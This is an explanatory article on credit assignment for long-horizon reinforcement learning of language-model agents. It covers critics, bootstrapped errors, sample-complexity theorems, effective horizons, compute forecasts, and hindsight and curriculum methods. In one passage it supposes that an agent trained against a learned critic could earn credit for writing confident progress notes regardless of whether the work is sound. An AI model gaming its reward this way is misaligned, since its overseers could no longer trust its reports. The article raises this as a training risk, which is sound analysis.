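$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})}-\log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}=\log\frac{P(a_t\mid s_t,\text{pass})}{P(a_t\mid s_t,\text{fail})}$$

A token that is twice as common in passing attempts as in failing ones doubles the odds of a pass. The TPPO critic therefore predicts one such change per token and adds them up, instead of predicting each state's value separately. It learns from the same final rewards as before. TPPO's average score on the seven mathematics tests was 7.0 points higher than PPO's with the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points higher with the 8-billion-parameter model.

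The critic itself improved much less. When both kinds of critic learned from the same fixed agent, the new one predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for the other. Many of the true changes are tiny and hard to measure, which pulls any critic's score towards 50%. The main experiments also used λ = 1, where the critic's mistakes add noise but no bias. The same mistakes would matter more at a smaller λ, because the critic's estimates would partly replace the final reward.

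### Giving the critic extra information

Trainers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the agent never gets. One task in *Le Critique* was a Sudoku puzzle in which the agent filled one cell per turn, with up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. An ordinary critic did worse than GRPO's group average. It practically had to solve the puzzle to judge a half-filled grid. A critic that also received the solved grid beat both, and this was the largest gain from extra information on any of the four tasks.

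The information must not depend on the action under evaluation. A reference solution qualifies, as do the marking criteria and the results of other attempts at the same task. The attempt's own final mark does not. A critic that could read it would predict it perfectly, R − V would always be zero, and the agent would learn nothing. (Hindsight methods, which a later section covers, use the known result in other ways.)

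Giving the critic extra information doesn't always help. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, reference answers sped up learning on a set of 40,300 mathematics problems. On the set of 1,460, they also made accuracy on new problems peak and decline earlier. On writing tasks that another model graded against a rubric, giving the critic the rubric brought no gain. Open-ended research has no solved grid to give the critic, but a critic for the research agent could still receive the reviewer's marking criteria or the marks of other projects on the same question.

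Venkatraman and colleagues also tried a baseline that starts as the group average and shifts towards the critic as the critic's predictions improve. On Sudoku, this recovered much of the performance lost with the ordinary critic. The baseline came to rely on the critic more on Sudoku than on any other task, which suggests that the critic eventually became useful but that its poor early predictions did lasting harm.

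### Errors along a chain of predictions

A critic can be trained directly on the final reward only once that reward is available. The alternative is *bootstrapping*, in which the critic's later predictions serve as targets for its earlier ones. In the simplest form, the final reward is the target for the prediction at the last state, that prediction is the target for the one before it, and so on back to the start. Each prediction can pick up errors from the one after it and add its own.

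In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured this in a simulated combination lock. The agent must choose correctly between two actions in each of up to 4,096 states, and a single mistake sends it back to the first state. One learner copied values back one step at a time, and another copied them back 64 steps at a time. With 4,096 states, the first learner needs a chain of 4,096 copies to carry the final reward back to the start, and the second needs 64.

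As the lock got longer, the one-step learner's performance fell faster than the 64-step learner's. Consecutive predictions agreed about equally well for both learners, but the one-step learner's predictions were much further from the true values, and their errors grew with distance from the goal. A larger network or a lower learning rate helped little or not at all. Predictions can therefore look consistent from one step to the next and still be badly wrong at the start.

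The team then tested simulated robots on four long tasks, such as moving eight cubes or steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The learners trained on fixed recordings of up to a billion steps. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. The team tried networks up to 35 times larger for one method, but this was not enough either. Copying values back several steps at a time, with the same network, improved results substantially on many tasks.

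Some tasks also required shortening the policy's horizon by having one network choose a subgoal and another choose the actions to reach it. The team's own method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons. A version of it was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered all four.

The drawback of longer jumps is that they credit a state with whatever the recorded behaviour did next, good or bad. Park and colleagues note that their approach assumes the recordings are close to optimal over short stretches. Robots learning from old recordings also differ greatly from language models learning from their own attempts. The language-model critics that train on the actual final reward avoid the chain of estimates, but they can't be updated until the episode finishes.

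### Training before the mark arrives

A critic can let the agent start learning before an episode ends. ByteDance tested this on short episodes in *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), where the model wrote mathematics answers of up to 24,000 tokens in stretches of 8,000. After each stretch, the trainers used the critic's predictions to update the policy on the new tokens, even if the answer was unfinished. They trained the critic only on finished answers, using the actual rewards.

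The model scored 62% on AIME 2024, slightly above VAPO, and training took 60% less time than with a comparable method that waited for whole answers. The cuts did little damage partly because λ was 0.95, which gave almost no weight to errors more than a few hundred tokens ahead. A cut therefore affected only the tokens just before it. The result shows that a good critic can stand in for a final reward two stretches away, but it doesn't tell us whether one can do so when the reward is three weeks away.

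Taylor and Taylor point out that starting early also brings the critic's bias into the updates. With one update a day, the research agent's trainers could use each day's actions that evening, which would cut the policy lag from 21 updates to about one. But the critic's training targets would still arrive three weeks late and describe an older agent. If the agent has become better at analysis since then, good data is worth more than the critic predicts. The trainers could instead use the prediction at the end of each day as the target for that day's earlier states. This would keep the critic more current, but the final reward would have to pass through a chain of 21 links to reach the first day.

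An agent trained this way learns to do whatever raises the critic's prediction. If past projects with confident progress notes usually passed, the agent may earn credit for writing confident notes whether or not the work is sound, until enough final marks have corrected the critic.

Suppose the critic that ranks the two datasets in the wrong order corrects its predictions only on day 19, when the main analysis fails or succeeds. With GAE over the whole project and α = 0.4, that correction has a weight of about 12% in the advantage estimate for the first hour. The expected advantage of the better dataset is then −0.05 + 0.15 × 0.12, or about −0.03, so the agent learns to avoid it. If a quick check on the first day had corrected the predictions, the weight would have been 89% and the expected advantage +0.08, close to the true value of 0.1.

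With daily updates that use each action only once, the day-19 correction never changes the credit given to actions in the first hour of that project, so it can only help later projects. The final mark trains the critic to rate such a dataset differently, and the next agent to choose one gets more accurate credit immediately. This works best for choices that resemble those in many earlier projects, and a research project's most important choice may have few precedents. The effective horizon can therefore cover all three weeks for consequences the critic has learned to predict, but only a day for those it hasn't.

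## How fast does the cost of learning grow with the horizon?

When T separate decisions matter equally, the 4/Δ² calculation gives a minimum of about 4T episodes, so doubling the number of decisions doubles that minimum. But the calculation applies to a learner that looks only at the final reward and learns every decision separately. Theorists study the best possible learner and measure its *sample complexity*, the number of episodes it needs before it can reliably find a policy whose expected reward is within a small margin ε of the best possible.

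### Long episodes with few states

In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal asked how sample complexity depends on the episode length H. To compare long and short tasks fairly, they scaled rewards so that the total for an episode never exceeds 1. For every known method, the number of episodes needed grew at least in proportion to H, and Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that no method could avoid such growth.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved the conjecture false. With |S| states, |A| actions and a probability δ of failure, their algorithm needs at most

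$$O\!\left(\frac{|S|^3|A|^3\log^2 H}{\varepsilon^3}\,\log\frac{|S||A|}{\varepsilon}\left(|S|^2|A|\log\frac{H|S|}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac1\delta\right)\right)$$

episodes. H appears only inside logarithms. With 10 states, 2 actions and ε = 0.1, doubling the episode from 30,240 steps to 60,480 raises the bound by only about 19%.

A long episode in a small environment visits the same states many times, so the algorithm gets many trials from one episode. It records what happened each time it took a given action in a given state. It can then simulate a new policy by drawing on these records, using each one only once per simulation, and it runs a real episode only if the records are likely to run out. It can use the same records to test many policies. The algorithm tests a list of policies that is certain to include a nearly optimal one, and the number of episodes it needs grows only with the logarithm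 of the list's length.

A pass-or-fail reward at the end fits the theorem's assumption about rewards. The result is also consistent with the minimum of 4T episodes, because an agent with only ten states makes roughly the same few decisions thousands of times.

The theorem is of little use for language-model agents, though, because their state is everything they have read and written so far, which never recurs. Even with two choices per step, there are 2ᵗ possible histories after t steps, so a bound that is polynomial in the number of states becomes exponential in the horizon. A neural network can treat similar histories alike, but the theorem does not cover this.

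The bound is also enormous even for tiny problems, at about 13 trillion episodes in the ten-state example, leaving out an unspecified constant. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it grows faster with the number of states and actions than earlier bounds do. Their theorem also doesn't limit the computation required. The list of candidates contains the best policy for every environment on a fine grid of possible environments, which in this example would mean well over 10¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. So the theorem shows that longer episodes alone needn't greatly increase the number of episodes needed, but it doesn't give a practical way to learn a real long task.

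### How far ahead must the learner search?

Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a property that would explain which tasks ordinary reinforcement learning can solve. Their definition of the effective horizon comes from a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). To choose the first action, GORP tries every sequence of k actions. It runs each sequence m times, acting randomly afterwards until the episode ends, and averages the total rewards. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average and moves on to the next step.

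With T steps and A possible actions, this takes T·Aᵏ·m episodes, or T²Aᵏm steps. The effective horizon combines the depth of the search with the number of random continuations:

$$H_{\text{eff}}=\min_k\left(k+\log_A m_k\right)$$

Here m_k is the smallest m that gives GORP at least a 50% chance of finding the best policy. The total number of environment steps is then T² multiplied by A to the power of the effective horizon.

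Consider a task with 20 steps and two actions per step, one right and one wrong. The only reward comes at the end and equals the number of right choices. If GORP makes the right first choice and plays the rest at random, it averages 1 + 9.5 = 10.5 points, compared with 9.5 after the wrong choice. The random choices add noise with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. About 20 continuations per action give GORP a better-than-even chance of getting all 20 choices right. This takes 20 steps × 2 actions × 20 continuations = 800 episodes, and the effective horizon is about 1 + log₂ 20 ≈ 5.

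Now suppose the agent earns a reward only if all 20 choices are right. After the right first choice, random play succeeds once in 524,288 attempts. The learner can do little better than work through the 1,048,576 possible sequences, and the effective horizon is about 20. Both tasks have the same length and delay, but in the first task a good early choice improves the result even when the agent plays badly afterwards.

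Sometimes the results of random play are misleading and the agent must search deeper. Suppose a difficult dataset earns a mark of 90 if the agent cleans it properly and 0 if it doesn't, while an easy dataset earns 60 either way. If an agent acting at random cleans properly half the time, the difficult dataset averages 45 and looks worse than the easy one. A search two steps deep tries the difficult dataset together with proper cleaning and finds the 90.

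To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 environments from Atari games, the Procgen video-game benchmark and the MiniGrid puzzles. They listed every state of each environment so they could calculate the best policy exactly. Episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps, and the environments contained no randomness.

In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if it played randomly from then on. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. The table compares the effective horizon with earlier formulas for both PPO and DQN, which learns a value for each action. The correlations measure how well each formula ranked tasks by the number of steps the algorithm needed, and the accuracies give how often the formula correctly predicted whether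 the algorithm would succeed.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation, PPO | Accuracy, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Accuracy, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for the episode's length | 0.24 | 63% | 0.15 | 76% |
| Number of states, actions and steps | 0.26 | 67% | 0.31 | 77% |
| Time for random play to try everything | 0.35 | 72% | 0.27 | 85% |
| How far ahead rewards affect the choice | 0.69 | 75% | 0.58 | 85% |
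| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 86% | 0.74 | 86% |

This is strong evidence that the episode's length is a poor guide to difficulty. The effective horizon's advantage is clearest for PPO; for DQN, it predicted success barely better than two of the older formulas. All the accuracies are somewhat inflated, because they were calculated using whichever cut-off best separated successes from failures.

The formula gives only a rough estimate of how many steps training takes. It was typically wrong by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million training steps, compared with about 10²⁵ from the worst-case formula. Both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million.

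The definition also works with an already trained policy in place of random play. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in 82 environments and report that it correctly predicted how much starting from a pre-trained policy would help PPO. This version is more relevant to language models, because random typing would never complete a research project, while a pre-trained agent may do so often enough to show which early choices help.

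Nobody can calculate the effective horizon of a three-week research project, because the calculation needs a complete table of the project's states. The measure also doesn't account for *generalization*, the ability to apply a lesson from one situation to similar ones, which language models depend on heavily. BRIDGE therefore supports the general idea but doesn't provide a number for long research tasks.

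### Does a final mark cost more than marks for every step?

A *process reward* scores intermediate steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that with an outcome reward alone, the learner sees what happened at each step but not whether the step was correct. Many researchers assumed that this makes learning on long tasks fundamentally harder, and companies paid people to label individual steps.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, challenged that assumption for learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Their method works out step rewards from totals, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from enough receipts that show only the total. It chooses a reward model r so that the predicted step rewards of each attempt add up to its actual reward R:

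$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\sum_{\text{attempts}}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)-R\right)^2$$

The learner can then use any algorithm designed for step rewards. For the estimated value of a policy to be within ε of its true value, the number of recorded attempts must be roughly

$$n\approx\frac{H^3\,C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where |𝓡| is the number of reward models under consideration. C measures *coverage*. It is the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some state more often than the recorded agent did.

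Suppose the recorded agent chose randomly between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always makes the right choice. If the state shows only the step number, each right choice is twice as common under the new policy, so C = 2. The complete sequence of right choices is about a million (2²⁰) times as common. Earlier analyses often relied on the ratio for complete sequences, which made learning from outcome rewards look infeasible on long tasks. Jia and colleagues proved that the ratio for single steps is enough.

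Much of this advantage disappears for language models, because their state includes the whole history. Covering the state at the last step requires covering the complete sequence that led to it, so C is again a million.

A good starting model can still keep C small. Suppose the agent already passes a quarter of its projects, and only its own choices vary between attempts. A new policy that reproduced only the passing attempts would follow each of them four times as often, so C would be 4 however long the project was. At the 0.7% pass rate of the earlier 500-step example, C would be about 150. But the basic theorem requires good coverage of every policy the learner might choose, not just the successful one.

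Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between outcome and process rewards in practice probably comes from poor algorithms, since the statistical difference is only polynomial. Their argument is weaker for very long tasks, because a polynomial factor can still be very large. Doubling H multiplies their bound by eight, and for the research agent H³ is about 3 × 10¹³. This is an upper bound, so learning may need far less data, but the theorem doesn't show that the amount needed is practical.

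Their paper also shows how to make valid step rewards from final marks if the learner can run extra attempts. It can reward each action with its advantage under any fixed policy μ, because these advantages add up to the improvement over μ:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

The policy that maximizes this reward is therefore also the best policy for the original task. Rewarding each action with the probability of a pass can fail because the agent then earns reward for every step it spends in a promising position, whether or not the project succeeds.

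### When outcome rewards become exponentially worse

An agent that learns through its own attempts must also find the informative situations itself. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for doing this. The algorithm favours policies that could still be very good given the final rewards seen so far. It also runs each policy for part of an episode and then switches to a fixed reference policy, which helps separate the effects of earlier actions from those of later ones.

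The bound on the number of episodes is proportional to C_cov·H³/ε², apart from a factor for the complexity of the reward and value models. The *coverability* C_cov is small if a single collection of data could cover everything that any candidate policy might do. Under this condition, the bound is roughly H times the best comparable one for process rewards. For the research agent, that could still mean 30,000 times as many projects.

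The algorithm has to estimate rewards and long-term values together. Chen and colleagues show that a learner that first fits a reward model and then explores with it can get stuck, in the worst case permanently, where its attempts produce no useful information.

They also construct a task with only two steps, in which the agent knows how its actions change the state and d unknown numbers determine the rewards. About d²/ε² episodes are enough if the agent receives a reward after each step, but if it receives only the total at the end, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d.

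This can happen when the two rewards cancel. Suppose the first reward rises steadily as the agent's settings approach the best ones, and the second subtracts the same amount unless the settings are already very close. A learner that sees the first reward separately can follow it to the best settings, but one that sees only the total gets the same number almost everywhere and has to guess which way to go. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in a million lies within 60 degrees of the right one, so guessing is very unlikely to work.

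The two results differ in coverability. When it is small, learning from outcome rewards takes at most a polynomial factor more data than learning from step rewards. When it is huge and the problem is easy only because the rewards follow a simple formula, hiding the step rewards can remove that advantage. The exponential example has only two steps, so its difficulty doesn't come from episode length.

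A three-week research project has an enormous number of possible histories, so nothing guarantees that its coverability is small. Pre-training helps by concentrating the agent's attempts on sensible histories, but it helps less with research strategies that the starting model almost never tries.

### Estimates from real training

Ajeya Cotra tried to put the cost of long horizons into a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. In Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, the "effective horizon length" is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to a model helps or hurts. For a change that affects one decision, this is what 4/Δ² estimates. Cotra measures it in subjective seconds, meaning seconds of experience at human speed, and multiplies it by the other costs of training:

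$$\text{training computation}=F\times H_{\text{eff}}\times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, P is its number of parameters, and K and α are constants that Cotra estimated from earlier training results.

One example in the forecast is a model with about 3 billion parameters that learns new video games as quickly as a person. Cotra estimated that training it with an effective horizon of one hour would take 2 × 10²⁵ operations and cost about $200 million. The same formula gives about $60,000 for a horizon of one second and $100 billion for three weeks. For the full forecast, Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible and called this the largest source of uncertainty.

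Cotra also explains why the effective horizon may be much shorter than the task. Imagine a simulated body that is very hard to control and earns a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move takes a great deal of data but gives quick feedback. Learning to keep going left requires feedback over 10,000 steps, but it is a simple lesson. If the quick skill makes up 999 parts in 1,000 of what the model must learn, the average horizon is

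$$\frac{999\times1+1\times10{,}000}{1{,}000}\approx 11\text{ steps}$$

Cotra suggests that OpenAI Five benefited in this way, because its excellent fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy. The calculation depends on dividing a network's learning into separate skills, which Cotra admits may not make sense.

Three years later, *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* tested how the amount of data needed grows with the horizon. The agent had to name handwritten digits and got a reward immediately after each answer. The researchers made the task harder by also crediting each answer with the rewards for later answers, over a horizon h that ranged from 1 to 256. The digits were independent, so the later rewards added only noise.

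For a basic policy gradient, they showed that the variance of the update is approximately

$$\Sigma+\Pi\left(h+\frac1h-2\right)$$

where Σ is the noise of the task itself and Π is the noise from imperfect credit assignment. When h = 1, the second term is zero. For large h, it grows in proportion to h. The number of answers needed to reach 99% accuracy should therefore be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h, and the experiments mostly agreed. The fit was worse for short horizons and large models, possibly because of poor training settings.

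These results count single answers, whereas the theorems count whole episodes. Naming digits is one habit that the agent repeats at every step. An episode lasts h steps, so if the total number of steps needed grows in proportion to h, the number of episodes needed stays the same. This agrees with the calculation for recurring habits and explains why linear growth here does not conflict with the theorem on small environments.

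The experiment also involves no planning, because no answer affects what comes next. It measures how much training is needed to ignore irrelevant rewards, but doesn't measure how much is needed to discover a good long-range strategy. The researchers add that it is unclear whether the part of the training that grows with the horizon ever becomes the larger part on realistic tasks. They found that a model needed about 2,000 times as much training on a one-against-one version of Dota 2 as on the digit task with h = 1. A longer horizon could explain some of this, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

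### Longer tasks since then

AI systems have since become much better at long tasks, but this progress alone doesn't show whether effective horizons were short all along. Faster growth in effective computation, which includes gains from better algorithms, could also have made training over longer horizons possible. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an analysis that found Cotra had underestimated the yearly rate of that growth.

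The AI Futures Project expects each further increase in task length to be easier than the last. People handle long projects by dividing them into stages, keeping notes and learning missing skills along the way. Going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks may require many such abilities, while going from one-year tasks to hundred-thousand-year tasks may require few new ones. The argument is reasonable but rests mainly on how people work. The group also points to faster growth in METR's time horizons since 2024, but those measurements are imprecise. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

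Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* treats ease of checking as more important than the length of the work. The author expected that, by the end of 2026, AI systems would succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided the results are easy to check and the tasks need few new ideas. For 90% reliability, the author expected the limit to be only hours or days. Easy checks let an agent find and fix its mistakes as it works, and they let trainers give rewards at many points. The research agent's experiments may provide some checks of this kind, but whether it chose a worthwhile question may remain unclear until the reviewer's mark on day 21.

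## What have experiments with delayed rewards found?

To test what an agent learns in practice from a single late reward, researchers need a task with an early choice, a long middle that has little to do with that choice, and a final reward that depends on it. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups built such tasks for small agents in simple simulated worlds. More recent experiments train language-model agents on more realistic tasks, but they mostly measure only how often the agent succeeds.

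### An early choice, a distracting middle and a late reward

Hung and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, gave an agent a three-part task in a simulated 3D world. In the first part, the agent can find a coloured square somewhere in the rooms but gets no reward for doing so. It then spends 30 seconds collecting apples for rewards. In the last part, it sees several squares and gets a reward for choosing the colour it saw at the start. Any reward that results from searching for the square therefore comes only after the apples.

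Ordinary training failed to teach the agent to search. With steep discounting, the final reward contributed little to the return in the first part. Reducing the discounting made the final reward count, but it also made all the apples count, and random variation in the apple harvest hid the effect of having seen the square.

Hung and colleagues proposed *temporal value transport*, which uses the agent's memory to pass credit to an earlier moment without going through the steps in between. When the agent reads strongly from its memory of that moment, the algorithm adds a share of the reward the agent now expects to the reward for that moment. If an agent recalls the square while choosing a colour, its earlier search for the square therefore receives credit. Agents trained this way learned to look for the square. The method works only if the agent recalls the decisive moment. For example, a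 research agent analysing a dataset on day 19 would send credit back to the first day only if it reread its notes from that day during the analysis.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) spreads the final reward over the episode. It trains a network to read an episode step by step and predict the final reward. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction, much as a critic credits a step when λ = 0. These rewards add up to the original one, so the best policy stays the same. RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods on artificial tasks with long delays, and on Atari games it helped most where rewards came late. But the network, like a critic, must first learn from final rewards which steps matter.

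The *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, or bsuite (Osband and colleagues, 2020), includes small standard tests of the problem. In the umbrella test, the agent sees a weather forecast and decides once, at the start, whether to take an umbrella. Each later step until the last gives a random reward of +1 or −1, whatever the agent does. The last step gives a reward of +1 if the umbrella decision suited the weather and −1 if it did not. The test's length ranges from 1 to 100 steps.

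This test shows exactly how a distracting middle raises the cost of learning. If a choice changes the average total reward by Δ, and everything else gives the total a variance of σ², the earlier estimate of 4/Δ² episodes becomes

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For a pass-or-fail mark with even odds, σ² is ¼ and the formula reduces to the earlier one. In the umbrella test, Δ is 2 and each random reward adds 1 to the variance, so n, the number of episodes needed, is about four times the number of middle steps. That is about 40 episodes for 10 middle steps and about 400 for 99. If the middle steps gave no reward, a few episodes would be enough at any length.

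A task with a single final reward has no apples or random rewards in the middle of the episode. Chance events there have the same effect if they affect the final reward, but the variance of a pass-or-fail reward can't exceed ¼, however long the episode is. A longer middle can still do harm by shrinking Δ or adding noise to the parameters that govern the early choice.

Another bsuite test, the discounting chain, offers five options at the first step. Their rewards arrive after 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 steps, and one reward is 1.1 while the others are 1. If the slowest option has the largest reward, an agent with γ = 0.99 values it about 0.41 times as much as the quickest one. The agent will choose correctly only if γ is above about 0.999. The test therefore shows whether discounting, rather than noise, makes an agent favor earlier rewards.

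Agents can also fail on such tasks because they forget. Ni and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, used two mazes to separate forgetting from poor credit assignment. In both, the agent walks down a long corridor and must turn the correct way at the end. In the passive maze, it sees a sign with the answer at the start, so it only has to remember it. In the active maze, it must first make a detour to read the sign, so training also has to credit the detour for a reward that comes only after the corridor. Agents built on transformers could remember a sign for 1,500 steps, but the transformer did not improve their long-range credit assignment.

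This distinction matters for language-model agents, which are transformers with very long contexts. On day 21, the research agent may be able to read everything it wrote on day 1. That helps it use its early choices, but it does not show whether training on the final mark has improved how it makes them.

### Judging each step after the outcome is known

Most experiments on language-model agents use two benchmarks. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, such as cleaning an object and putting it away, and allows at most 50 actions. WebShop is a simulated online shop with over a million products, where the agent must buy the item that fits an instruction. The usual limit is 15 actions, but trained agents often need only six to eight.

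Hindsight methods try to improve on GRPO's uniform credit by asking, once the outcome is known, how much more likely each action looks. The idea dates from 2019, when Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced *hindsight credit assignment*. For an action a in a situation s, Bayes' rule gives

$$\rho=\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{success})}{P(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}$$

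In the earlier example, the research agent picks dataset A half the time, but 60% of its successful projects used it, so ρ is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. An action that makes no difference has a ratio of 1.

The difficulty is to estimate the numerator. In HCAPO, from March 2026, Tan and colleagues let the language model do it:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task, each of which earns a reward at the end.
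2. The trainers show the model each situation again, together with the successful outcome, and measure how probable it now finds the action that it took. The model only scores existing text, so this adds about 8% to training time.
3. They divide this score by the average score of all the actions in the same attempt and limit the result to between 0.8 and 1.2.
4. They multiply the final reward by this ratio, standardise the result, and add it to the GRPO advantage. In successful attempts, they set any negative correction to zero.

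In a failed attempt the final reward is zero, so the hindsight term cannot separate the good steps from the bad ones. The third step is also a weak approximation. The formula divides by the probability of the same action without hindsight, but HCAPO divides by an average over other actions in other situations. For example, a routine action might have a probability of 0.95 with or without hindsight, while a decisive one rises from 0.2 to 0.4 with hindsight. The true ratios are 1 and 2. With HCAPO's settings and an average score of 0.95, single-token actions like these would get about 1.04 and 0.88, so the decisive action would get less credit than the routine one.

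Tan and colleagues found a related fault on ALFWorld. The model readily rated the final cleaning action as useful but sometimes gave lower scores to early preparations, such as walking to a place or opening a container. They averaged each action's credit with that of the next action, which raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 91.4% to 96.9% but made almost no difference to a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Long-range planning is mostly preparation, so a judge that undervalues preparation is a serious problem there, and moving credit back by one step would hardly help on a three-week project.

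### Comparing attempts that pass through the same situation

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, September 2026) estimates the hindsight ratio without querying the model. If each action leads to only one possible next state, the ratio equals the chance of success from the next state divided by the chance from the current one. The method estimates these chances by merging all eight attempts into one graph, in which identical states become a single point.

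Suppose all eight attempts reach the same kitchen. In four, the agent opens the fridge, and three of those later succeed. In the other four, it opens the cupboard, and one succeeds. Ignoring a small discount, the chance of success is 0.5 in the kitchen, 0.75 after opening the fridge and 0.25 after opening the cupboard. The step credit is the logarithm of the chance after the action divided by the chance before it, which is +0.41 for the fridge and −0.69 for the cupboard. Standardising turns these into +1 and −1, and the trainers add them to the GRPO advantage. The attempt that failed after the agent opened the fridge still gets positive step credit for that action, which HCAPO cannot provide.

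Eight attempts are very few for such a comparison. If the fridge and the cupboard were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 29% of the time. Standardising also gives a tiny difference between two options as much weight as a huge one. The method can still work over many updates, because chance differences cancel out and real ones add up.

It is unclear whether GraphHCA could work on long projects, because it needs several attempts to pass through exactly the same state. All attempts start from the same state, so it can always compare first actions, but two research projects would soon have no states in common. The step credit is zero at any state that occurs only once. The method's settings also multiply the estimated chance of success by 0.95 for each step away from success and treat all values below 0.01 as equal, so it can't distinguish between states 90 or more steps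 from success. To cover 30,240 actions, the trainers would have to raise the factor to about 0.99985.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (GACA), also from September, varies the weight given to such local comparisons. Each step's credit combines the credit of the whole attempt with a comparison among steps that began from the same observation. The local comparison gets more weight when the agent's response was improbable compared with its other responses in that attempt. Its weight is 75% for an average response and 100% for one that is twice as surprising.

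Surprise is an indirect sign of importance. The researchers tested part of the link by having a trained agent respond 32 times in each of 64 situations. In the situations with higher scores, two responses to the same situation led to different actions 18% of the time, compared with 10% in the others. So the score identifies moments when the agent might have acted differently, but not whether the difference mattered. An early mistake that the agent confidently makes every time would also get a low score.

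### Letting the agent cite its own important steps

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the summaries that long-running agents already have to write when their context fills up. In each summary, the agent cites the earlier turns that held critical evidence. *Self-Credit* then compares these citations across attempts at the same question. A cited turn gets extra positive credit if it resembles turns cited only in successful attempts, a heavier penalty if it resembles turns cited only in failed attempts, and no adjustment if both kinds of attempt cite it.

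The researchers at Meta tested this on web-research questions instead of ALFWorld and WebShop. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% with Self-Credit and 33.3% with GRPO. But the GRPO agent had no summaries and stopped after about 13 turns, compared with 39 for Self-Credit. SUPO is a better comparison because it also writes summaries but gives uniform credit. It reached 36.9%, so the new credit rule accounts for a gain of about 10 points. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the gain over SUPO was 8.5 points. The test set has only 83 questions, so these gains amount to roughly eight and seven questions.

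Yin and colleagues also checked whether the credit went to the right turns, which few other experiments do. They compared the agent's citations with the searches that had found a relevant document. On a measure that combines precision and coverage, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 60%, against 33% for random citations. When they trained with random citations instead of the agent's own, accuracy fell from 47.0% to 38.6%. This is good evidence that the agent can identify useful steps in a search. However, it is clear whether a search found the document, while the merit of a research question may not be clear even in hindsight.

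### Curricula that lengthen the task

Another approach changes the tasks instead of how credit is assigned. *h1* (Motwani and colleagues, 2025) joins short mathematics problems into chains in which each answer feeds into the next problem. The model gets a reward only for the final answer, and the chains get longer as the model improves. A model that solves each problem half the time completes a chain of ten about once in 1,000 attempts, which gives GRPO almost no signal. At 95% per problem, it completes 60% of such chains. Intermediate lengths give the model practice in carrying results forward, which single problems don't require. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical model, a curriculum can need exponentially fewer attempts than training on full-length chains from the start.

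A *reverse* curriculum keeps the task the same but starts the agent near the goal. In the earlier task with 20 steps and two actions per step, only a perfect sequence earns a reward, so random play from the beginning succeeds once in 1,048,576 attempts. From the last step, it succeeds half the time. Once the agent has mastered that step, the trainers can start it one step earlier, where it again succeeds half the time. The agent needs about 40 attempts in total to succeed once at every stage.

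This order also helps the agent learn early decisions that raise the reward only if it handles the later steps well. A reverse curriculum would train the research agent's analysis first, so when it practised choosing data, the choice would have its full effect on the mark.

*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) applied this to ALFWorld and WebShop. The agent starts near the end of a recorded successful attempt, and the starting point moves earlier once it succeeds reliably. From each starting point, the agent takes a few actions in eight separate trials, then tries twice to finish the task from every distinct situation it reached. The first few actions get credit according to how often the task succeeds from the situation they led to, and the later actions according to how the results of the two attempts compare. Once the agent can complete most tasks from the original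 start, a second stage trains it on situations it reaches by itself.

The second stage matters because practising along recorded solutions narrows the agent's behaviour. On WebShop, the average number of distinct situations that eight trials reached fell from 4.1 to 2.2, then rose to 6.7 when the second stage began. When all eight trials reach the same situation, there is nothing to compare, so the early actions get no signal.

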